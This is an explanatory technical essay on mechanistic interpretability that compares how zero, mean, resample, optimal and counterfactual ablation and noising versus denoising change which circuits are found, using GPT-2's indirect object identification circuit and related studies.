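# Do different ablation and patching methods find the same circuit, and what does it show when they do?

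## Circuits, interventions and three kinds of agreement

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network's internals produce its outputs. Much of their work is about circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a certain sort of sentence correctly. They look for circuits and test them by intervention, which means running the network, overwriting some of its internal values partway through, and measuring how the output changes. There are many ways to overwrite these values, and two methods can give different circuits for the same behaviour or different scores for the same circuit. When two methods agree, it takes some care to say what their agreement is evidence for.

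### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a bank of neurons), which works on each position separately. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have written.

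Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, it can be split into one term per earlier component. Treating each term as an edge gives a graph of the model. An attention head has three inputs (the query and key determine which positions it reads from, and the value determines what it copies), so each earlier component connects to it by three edges. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that most circuit research still uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges between them, all but about 1,200 of which run into attention heads.

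When researchers name a circuit, they claim that a small subgraph produces some behaviour, and that the behaviour would largely survive if the rest of the graph stopped carrying the relevant information. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that a full mechanistic explanation includes both the algorithm that the network carries out (the "what") and the place in the network where it does so (the "where"). A list of heads and edges gives the location but not the algorithm.

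### The running example: indirect object identification

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification, or IOI. The task is to finish a sentence with the name that has appeared once and not the one that has appeared twice. A pair of prompts looks like this:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
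- Corrupt: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to"

The correct continuation of the clean prompt is "Mary". The corrupt prompt has the same grammar but uses three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities. Anything that makes names in general more likely raises both logits and cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

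A model can solve the task by finding the names, removing any that repeats, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that they say carry out this procedure. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and attend back to the first. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads also detect the repetition, but in two steps. A Previous Token Head copies the first "John" onto the word after it, and an Induction Head at the second "John" finds that copy. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) bring the result to the end of the sentence, where they make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The three Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

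The remaining two groups are odder. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, which may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the name, but start doing so if someone disables the regular Name Movers. Disabling all the regular ones reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which surprised the researchers.

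Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks when they built the circuit. It is a claim about attention heads.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

An activation is the value a component outputs on a given run. Ablation replaces an activation during the run to remove the information it carried. Patching replaces it with an activation saved from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For IOI, an experimenter runs the model on the corrupt prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt with one head's output replaced by the saved one and measures the logit difference. If the difference collapses, that head was carrying information about the names that the behaviour needs. Putting corrupt activations into a clean run is called noising, and putting clean activations into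 a corrupt run is called denoising.

Several named methods vary this one operation:

- Zero ablation writes in zeros.
- Mean ablation writes in the average activation over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation writes in the activation from another prompt.
- Optimal ablation writes in the constant that does least damage to the model's output on the task.
- Path patching replaces an activation only along chosen edges or paths.
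- Causal scrubbing swaps activations between all inputs that a stated hypothesis treats as equivalent.
- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what patching each component or edge would do.

Researchers use interventions for two different jobs. In discovery they overwrite components or edges, often one at a time, and keep the ones that matter. In evaluation they take a finished circuit, overwrite everything outside it, and ask how much of the behaviour survives. The answer is the circuit's faithfulness. For IOI the usual measure is the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

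faithfulness = 100 × (F(correct) − F(incorrect)) / (M(correct) − M(incorrect))

M stands for the logits of the full model and F for the logits when everything outside the circuit is overwritten. A score of 100% means the circuit separates the two names exactly as well as the full model. Above 100% it separates them more strongly, and below zero it gives the wrong name the higher logit. The logit difference between the names averaged 3.56 in the full model and 0.46 less in Wang and colleagues' circuit, a score of 87%.

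A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit would be perfectly faithful on its own, yet would leave out half of the mechanism. They also scored a cut-down version of their own circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so on faithfulness alone it was no worse than the circuit they proposed. They could tell the two apart only by knocking out further heads in both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two degraded together. The cut-down circuit failed that test easily. The larger one did better, but a deliberate search still found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model.

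### Six choices behind one number

The 87% is a score under particular settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that six choices fix an ablation experiment:

1. Granularity: how finely to cut up the model, for instance into layers, heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons.
2. Type of component: whether to overwrite a node (a component's output as every later component receives it), a single edge, or a whole path from input to output.
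3. Replacement value: zeros, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise.
4. Token positions: whether to overwrite at every token or only at chosen ones.
5. Direction: whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupt run.
6. Set: whether to overwrite the circuit itself or its complement, meaning everything else.

What counts as a good result depends on whether the intervention destroys or restores the signal, and on whether it targets the circuit or its complement. Destroying the signal in the circuit should disrupt the behaviour, while destroying it in the complement should leave the behaviour intact. Restoring the signal in the circuit should bring the behaviour back, while restoring it in the complement should have no effect. Researchers must also choose an output measure, which Miller and colleagues treat separately.

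They then tabulated seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination: Vig and colleagues on gender bias, Meng and colleagues on factual recall, Wang and colleagues on IOI, Conmy and colleagues on the automated search method ACDC, Heimersheim and Janiak on Python docstrings, Hanna and colleagues on "greater than" comparisons, and Nanda and colleagues on recalling which sport an athlete plays.

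| Study | Granularity | Component | Replacement value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean prompt | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean prompt | Chosen | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Path (discovery), node (evaluation) | Mean | Chosen | Destroy | Complement |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupt prompt | All | Destroy | Complement |
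| Docstrings | Heads | Node | Clean prompt | Chosen (discovery), all (evaluation) | Restore | Circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupt prompt | All | Destroy | Complement |
| Sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupt prompt | Chosen | Destroy | Complement |

Some studies differ only slightly in method, such as the greater-than and sports studies, which differ only in token positions. The docstring and IOI studies differ more. The docstring study restored a signal inside its circuit, whereas the IOI study removed one everywhere outside its circuit, so their percentages are not on the same scale. Miller and colleagues could change the IOI circuit's score substantially by changing these settings. Wang and colleagues found their circuit with one type of intervention and scored it with another.

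### What it could mean for two methods to agree

Suppose someone reports that two methods "agree" about IOI. They might mean any of the following.

- Component agreement: used for discovery, the methods pick out mostly the same heads or edges. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of components or edges two circuits share divided by the number in either.
- Score agreement: used for evaluation, the methods give one fixed circuit similar faithfulness.
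- Explanatory agreement: results from both methods favour the same account of what the model computes over rival accounts of the same behaviour.

Most people want explanatory agreement from circuit research, but it is the hardest kind to measure. Papers therefore tend to report overlaps and scores, and leave readers to infer whether the explanations agree.

The overlap between two circuits does not reliably track their faithfulness scores. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used edge attribution patching (attribution patching applied to edges) to find IOI circuits. The smallest one that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack a component or connection that the behaviour depends on.

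Two methods can also both score highly while ranking different components at the top. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, ran six discovery algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the top-ranked components with fifteen core heads from the hand-found circuit. Edge attribution patching recovered 60% of those heads and contextual decomposition recovered none. Yet contextual decomposition's circuit scored 0.89 on a patching test and 1.00 under zero ablation, while edge attribution patching's scored 1.00 and 0.88. Two details make this contrast somewhat weaker. Twelve of contextual decomposition's top fifteen components were MLP blocks, which a list of heads could not have included. And at the setting Seth and colleagues chose, a circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components, so the high scores are for circuits much larger than the fifteen components compared.

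Low overlap between circuits is sometimes little cause for concern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models as they copied sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. A shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models computed anything different for common and rare tokens.

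In other cases, the explanations conflict. Mahale varied the settings of one circuit-finding library on IOI and used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour is located. The most common statement, at 41%, was that it is in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, was that it is in the late layers. Circuit size explains part of this difference (the "early" circuits were mostly large and the "late" ones mostly small), but a reader given only one of the statements could not know that.

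Even when two methods select the same components and give them the same scores, they may not show what those components do. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John", but they could do this by passing on either the name (avoid "John") or the position (avoid the fourth word). Both accounts involve the same heads. Replacing the heads' activations with those from a corrupt prompt containing three unrelated names removes both signals, because no name is repeated. Using zeros or a mean over such prompts would also remove both. All three replacements could therefore produce the same heads and scores without showing which signal the heads pass on.

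Wang and colleagues needed prompts that separated the two signals. Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences where the position signal had changed reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. So these earlier heads mostly pass on the repeated name's position.

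Méloux and colleagues showed that even an exhaustive search for circuits can leave the explanation ambiguous. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), and then tested every possible circuit inside it. Many reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Even for a single circuit, they could find several incompatible ways to read its neurons as logic gates, each consistent with the activations. Nobody can run that search on a language model, so we don't know how often circuits there are this ambiguous. But the XOR example shows that two analyses can find the same circuit, with a perfect score, and still explain it differently.

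Tests can also agree because they share a limitation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the answer barely changed, because the neurons output nearly the same thing whatever the question is. The model needs that signal, but nothing in the results suggests that it encodes knowledge about capitals.

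## What zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation remove

Many disagreements between ablation methods, including the one over Yavuz's 12 neurons, arise because the methods remove different parts of an activation. Part of an activation stays the same from prompt to prompt, and part of it varies.

### The constant part and the varying part

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a component's output on a prompt x as

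a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average output over some reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is how far its output on x departs from that average. By construction δ averages to zero. Call its variance σ². An ablation writes a replacement value r over a(x):

- Zero ablation: r = 0.
- Mean ablation: r = μ.
- Resample ablation: r = a(x′), where x′ is a prompt drawn independently from the same set.
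- Counterfactual ablation: r = a(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x that keeps most of its words but changes the ones the task depends on.

Many papers call both of the last two "resample ablation". The corrupt IOI prompt with Gary, Nora and Naomi is a counterfactual in this sense.

Now suppose the rest of the model reads the activation linearly, so that the output moves in direct proportion to it. Taking the proportion as 1, the error in the output is a(x) − r, and the expected squared error is:

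- Zero: E[(μ + δ(x))²] = μ² + σ². The cross term 2μE[δ(x)] vanishes because δ averages to zero.
- Mean: E[δ(x)²] = σ².
- Resample: E[(δ(x) − δ(x′))²] = σ² + σ² = 2σ². The cross term vanishes here because x and x′ are independent.

Zero ablation therefore removes both the constant and varying parts of the activation, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resampling also keeps the constant part, but it adds the variation from another prompt, which doubles the error.

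Suppose a model gives equal weight to the outputs of two components, A and B. A's output is large and nearly constant, while B's varies a lot around an average of zero.

| Component | μ | σ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A looks more than twice as important as B under zero ablation, but B looks 16 times as important as A under mean ablation. Both results are correct, and a researcher who kept only the top component would get a different circuit from each. Mean and resample ablation always rank the two in the same order, because the resample error is exactly twice the mean error. When a linear readout is a fair description, agreement between those two methods follows from arithmetic and shouldn't make anyone more confident in the ranking.

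Researchers estimate the mean from a sample of prompts. With n independently drawn prompts, the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n), which falls from 2σ² at n = 1 (plain resampling) towards σ² as n grows. Miller and colleagues saw this pattern in the IOI circuit. When they ablated the heads outside it, resampling gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, and faithfulness under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. The formula explains the direction of these differences but doesn't predict their size, because faithfulness is not a squared error.

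### When the readout is not linear

When the readout is nonlinear, mean ablation can show total damage where resample ablation shows none. Suppose an activation is +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and the model outputs its absolute value, which is 1 on every prompt. The average activation is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0. Resample ablation replaces the activation with +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1.

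In this example, only the sign varies and the model doesn't use it, so neither method removes any information about the prompt that the model was using. All the damage under mean ablation comes from replacing the component's output with 0, a value that the component never produces and the rest of the model has never received.

### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later computation needs, while spoofing inserts false information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what the untouched components carry about the prompt, leaving the model in a state that never came up in training. The absolute-value example is a case of spoofing without deletion.

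Their example is a model with two possible inputs, x and x′, and two possible labels. The model relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart, and it gives the right label for each input a probability of 1. Without the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss would then be log 2, or about 0.69, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But if an experimenter runs the model on x and replaces the component's value with its value from x′, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

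In this example, the value from x′ does the most harm possible, even though the component really produces it. This counts against the common argument that resampling is safe because it uses only values the component produces.

The same difference appears in benchmark scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods for identifying important components, once by patching everything else from another prompt and once by zeroing everything else. On some tasks, the accuracy score had a floor of 0 under patching but about 0.5 under zeroing. This would be expected if patched activations push the model towards the other prompt's answer while zeroed ones leave its accuracy at chance.

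In the linear case, the σ² that all the methods share is deletion in Li and Janson's terms, and the second σ² under resampling is spoofing. The μ² under zero ablation is also spoofing by their definition, because a value that is the same on every prompt carries no information about the prompt. Most of the argument about which method is right is over whether to accept that last classification.

### Optimal ablation

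One way to reduce spoofing is to look for the replacement value that causes the least of it. Li and Janson ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on the task without the component. By "without", they mean that the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt and so carries no information about it. They call any method that meets this condition a total ablation. Zero, mean and independent resample ablation all qualify, but counterfactual ablation doesn't, because π(x) is an edited copy of x and its activations can still carry information about x.

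Write M(X) for the full model's output on a random prompt X from the task, M(X, a) for its output with the component fixed at the value a, and L for the loss between them. The expected loss for a fixed value is

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g as small as possible. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a lower expected loss. The proof is short:

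1. Take any total ablation, and let R be its replacement value, which may be random. Suppose R comes out as r. Because R is independent of the prompt, knowing this says nothing about which prompt is in play, so the expected loss is still an average over the whole task, namely g(r).
2. By the definition of a*, g(r) is at least g(a*), whatever r is.
3. The method's overall loss is the average of g(R). An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is itself at least g(a*).

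The first step requires the replacement to be independent of the prompt. Otherwise, the replacement could equal the component's original output, and the loss would be zero.

For a linear readout with squared error, a* is the mean, so optimal ablation is the same as mean ablation. In the absolute-value example, a* is +1 or −1, and optimal ablation, like resampling, shows that the component's variation doesn't matter. There is generally no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

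They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small by ablating each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks in turn. They used counterfactual ablation with random distinct names as the reference, since it changes only the names in the sentence and so should cause few contradictions. "Counterfactual mean" in the table is the average activation over such prompts.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
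|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation is the outlier, as we would expect if many components have a sizeable constant part. The last column shows that GPT-2 is far from the linear case, where optimal and mean ablation would give the same loss. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation is only a third of the loss from mean ablation.

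The correlation of 0.907 is harder to interpret because counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth, and Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation may measure deletion better. Although the two methods rank components similarly, the losses they produce can differ greatly. Their losses are close for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must cause much higher losses when ablated that way.

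Resampling is at a particular disadvantage on the IOI task because the prompts come from several sentence templates. A randomly drawn prompt may differ from the original at almost every word, and the replacement values then clash with the rest of the sentence. Li and Janson found that resampling did much less damage on the "greater than" task, where all the prompts share one template. The damage from resample ablation depends heavily on what else changes between the two prompts.

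Li and Janson then searched for circuits with each method separately, using an algorithm that learns a probability of keeping each edge. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

Some of this is close to true by construction. For a fixed circuit, the theorem guarantees that the best constants do at least as well as means or independent resamples. That guarantee doesn't quite apply here, because Li and Janson restricted optimal ablation to one constant per component for all token positions, while mean ablation had a separate mean at each position. The 32% gap is more informative, since the theorem doesn't cover counterfactual ablation.

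A better argument for optimal ablation is that the IOI circuit people found by hand looks nearly optimal under it. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found one and losses 84–85% lower. This makes optimal ablation the more believable measure, but only if one trusts the detailed manual work behind the hand-found circuit.

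A fitted constant might also create the opposite problem by switching on a route the model doesn't normally use for the task, and the circuit would then get credit for it. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think a model is unlikely to keep many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. That is a reasonable guess, but GPT-2's Backup Name Movers show that some spare routes exist.

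### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues reach a different view by studying a case where the right answer is known in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know what each part is for. One Tracr model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers with one head each, but only the first MLP block and the second layer's head do anything.

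An edge runs from the input directly to that head. The model uses only the edge's information about token positions, which is the same for a given position in every prompt. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change and the method leaves the edge out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the information and makes the output worse, so it includes the edge.

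Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and two other search algorithms on X-Proportion and on a second Tracr model that reverses a sequence. All three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but they were graded against the circuits needed under zero ablation, and they appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the circuits needed under resampling. All three recovered those circuits perfectly.

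They conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until researchers choose an ablation method and a metric, because the ablation partly determines the task. For X-Proportion, the zero-ablation circuit is correct if the task includes tracking position, and the resampling circuit is correct if position is treated as given. For IOI, they suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to study only how the model picks between the names.

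Li and Janson hold that optimal ablation is the canonical method. The theorem singles it out given their question about the best performance without the component, and they count the extra damage under other total ablations as spoofing. The X-Proportion edge is a good test of this view because whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on how they implement optimal ablation. For single components, they fit a separate constant at each token position, with one shared constant for the late positions that only longer prompts reach. These constants can carry position information, so the edge would stay out of the circuit. For circuits, they fit one constant for all positions, which can't encode a token's position, so the edge should come back in. Both versions follow the definition of optimal ablation. They differ over whether ablation should preserve position information, which is the choice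 that Miller and colleagues describe.

The choice of prompts matters in the same way, because the constant is optimized for a particular set of them. On IOI sentences a name always comes next, so a constant can encode "output a name" without raising the loss. On ordinary text a name often doesn't come next, so that constant would raise the loss, and a component that detects when a name is due would look important. Optimal ablation determines which value to write in only after someone has chosen the prompts, the loss, the component and how to treat positions.

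Miller and colleagues' advice about zero ablation also has problems. One is that zero ablation alone can't make "deciding to output a name" part of the task, because the logit difference cancels out anything that raises all names' logits equally. Zeroing a component that does this won't change the score, so the output measure would have to change too.

A more basic problem is that zero is an arbitrary value. Each attention head in GPT-2 has a bias that adds the same vector to its output on every prompt. Moving that vector into the bias shared by the whole layer leaves the model's outputs unchanged, along with the effects of mean, resample and optimal ablation of the head, but it changes the effect of zero ablation because the head's output no longer includes the vector. So a zero-ablation score depends partly on where the weights store constants, and two otherwise identical models can get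 different scores.

Miller and colleagues seem right that researchers have to choose what background information the model keeps, and that they can't derive that choice from a theorem. But the methods still aren't equally good. If researchers choose to hold the constant background fixed, zero ablation is a poor measure of what they want, and Li and Janson's results give good reason to think that mean and resample ablation often exaggerate the damage. When the background itself is of interest, as in X-Proportion, it is clearer to remove the specific piece of background (here, position) than to write in zeros, which may not remove exactly that.

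Researchers sometimes use zero ablation anyway because of practical limits. Park and colleagues studied attention heads in models trained to reason through mathematics problems. The prompts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, and there is no natural reference set to average over. In a pilot test, they mean-ablated two groups of five heads, one that had emerged in reasoning training and one from the base model. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% for both groups. They then switched to zero ablation, which they describe as deliberately aggressive, and treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal. That caution is sensible because a method that separates two groups more sharply isn't necessarily more accurate, since the groups might differ mainly in their constant outputs.

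### Gaussian noise and token replacement

An earlier version of this dispute was about how to corrupt a prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied factual recall by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the words that name a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean activations in one part of the model at a time to see which parts brought back the answer "Paris". Other researchers instead replaced the subject with another, such as "The Colosseum".

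Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, which matched the earlier finding that the model retrieves facts from its early-to-middle layers. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored at once.

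On IOI, a head counted as detected if restoring it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. Token replacement and noise detected different heads under every output measure used. Measured by the probability of the right name, for instance, token replacement detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, while noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition Heads. Every head that either method detected was in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but neither method came close to finding the whole circuit.

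Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike anything in training. Their best evidence is a Duplicate Token Head that appeared to hurt performance under noise and had largely lost its usual attention pattern. In Li and Janson's terms, this is spoofing by contradiction. Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement, and most later circuit researchers have followed that advice when constructing corrupt prompts.

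Token replacement causes its own kind of spoofing. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI test, the second "John" became "Mary", so the corrupt prompt was a normal sentence whose right answer was "John". Activations from that prompt push the model towards "John", which is the wrong answer to the original prompt. Wang and colleagues' corrupt prompts use three unrelated names, so they don't favour either of the original names in this way.

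Noise does not always exaggerate peaks. Zhang and Nanda found a sharper peak with token replacement than with noise on some arithmetic tasks in another model. Li and Janson later repeated the factual-recall experiment, replacing the noisy subject embeddings with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak under noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on layers 15–23, restoration recovered an average of 1.7% under the optimal constant and 7.0% under noise. In this experiment, noise spread small effects over many layers and hid the large ones.

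### When agreement is nearly automatic

If μ is close to zero, then μ² + σ² is close to σ². Zero and mean ablation are then nearly the same operation, so they have to give nearly the same results.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units (single entries in the residual stream) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated those units and measured the drop in how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence. As a check, they did this with both zero and mean ablation and correlated the drops.

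In five models the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999, and the mean activation had a magnitude of roughly 0.0001 or less. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma. In GPT-2 XL, where the mean activation was often well away from zero, it was 0.541.

The 0.999 correlation between zero and mean ablation mostly shows that replacing activations with 0.0001 has the same effect as replacing them with 0. The mean was a single number, averaged over all units in all layers, rather than each unit's own average. Both methods would therefore have set a unit that always outputs 5 to about zero. The comparison couldn't show whether the constant part of a unit's output mattered, even though testing this is the usual reason to run mean ablation alongside zero ablation.

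Averaged over all seven models, zero and mean ablation agree less closely than the correlations suggest. Zero ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. Under mean ablation, the drops were 7.88% and 5.82%, so the gap between selected and random units shrank by about two thirds. Most of that change presumably comes from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, since the two methods barely differ in the other five models.

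Agreement between methods can also be uninformative when they all pick out a component that matters for every task. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the 24 attention layers and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on factual recall. Swapping in activations from another prompt, zeroing and mean ablation all ranked the first MLP block highest. But that block strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task, as Zhang and Nanda had noted, so its top rank is little evidence of how the model recalls facts.

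Agreement between methods is more informative in other cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads that matter for school-level word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Zero ablation cut performance on the problems by 40.6 points and mean ablation cut it by 36.3, while both lowered performance on general tasks by 1 point. Mean ablation leaves the heads' constant output in place, so most of the damage must come from losing the part that varies, whereas the damage from ablating Yavuz's neurons was just the loss of a steady signal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found more broadly that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt other tasks about as much as its own. This held across five models and six tasks, under both zero and mean ablation.

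Zero and mean ablation may agree on single components but disagree on whole circuits, because the constant parts of component outputs add up faster than the varying parts. Suppose k components feed one linear readout and vary independently, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Mean-ablating all of them gives an expected squared error of kσ², while zero-ablating them gives k²μ² + kσ². With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the two errors differ by 1% for a single component, but for 100 components they are 100 and 200. In a real model, some of the constant parts will cancel. Faithfulness tests are especially vulnerable to this disagreement because they ablate everything outside a circuit, which is usually most of the model.

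In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this account. They found a circuit of about 52 of the 672 attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B for judging sentiment in Indonesian and four related languages, and compared it with an equal number of heads that had scored close to zero for relevance. When they kept only one set and mean-ablated all the other heads, the circuit retained 91% of the model's accuracy on average and the low-scoring heads retained 62%. When they zeroed the other heads instead, the low-scoring heads did better, retaining 70% compared with 64% for the circuit.

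Nur'aini and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the chosen heads. Mean-ablating this circuit reduced the model's accuracy by 30% and zeroing it reduced accuracy by 16%, while ablating the low-scoring heads reduced it by about 6% under either method. The mean-ablation scores are somewhat biased in the circuit's favor, because the team had also used mean ablation to choose its heads.

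## Removing a signal or restoring it: why redundancy makes methods disagree

Two researchers can use the same prompts and replacement values and still find different circuits if one noises and the other denoises. Noising a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, while denoising a corrupt run shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods are not symmetric. Whether they find the same components depends on how those components combine.

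### Patching one component at a time

Suppose components A and B both feed component C, and only C affects the output directly. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt prompt.

First suppose C computes A AND B, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Noising either input sets that input to 0, so C drops to 0. Denoising only one input leaves the other corrupt, so C stays at 0.

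Now let C compute A OR B. Noising A doesn't change C, because B is still 1. Denoising A raises C from 0 to 1, even though B is still 0.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a case called ADDER, in which C outputs the sum of A and B. Each input contributes separately, so both removing a signal and restoring it detect that contribution.

| C computes | Clean output | Corrupt output | Output after noising A | Output after denoising A | Noising detects | Denoising detects |
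|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C | C |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C | A, B, C |
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Noising one component at a time misses components that back each other up, because the intact one still produces the behavior. When the behavior needs two components together, denoising one at a time misses them, because the other is still corrupted.

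Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put a number on this gap:

- noising effect = clean output − output after noising
- denoising effect = output after denoising − corrupt output
- interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

For component A, the interaction is 1 under AND, −1 under OR and 0 under a sum. GPT-2's IOI circuit has both positive and negative interactions. Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads have almost no effect under denoising, because they matter only when other heads are active. The Backup Name Movers have a negative interaction, as in the OR case.

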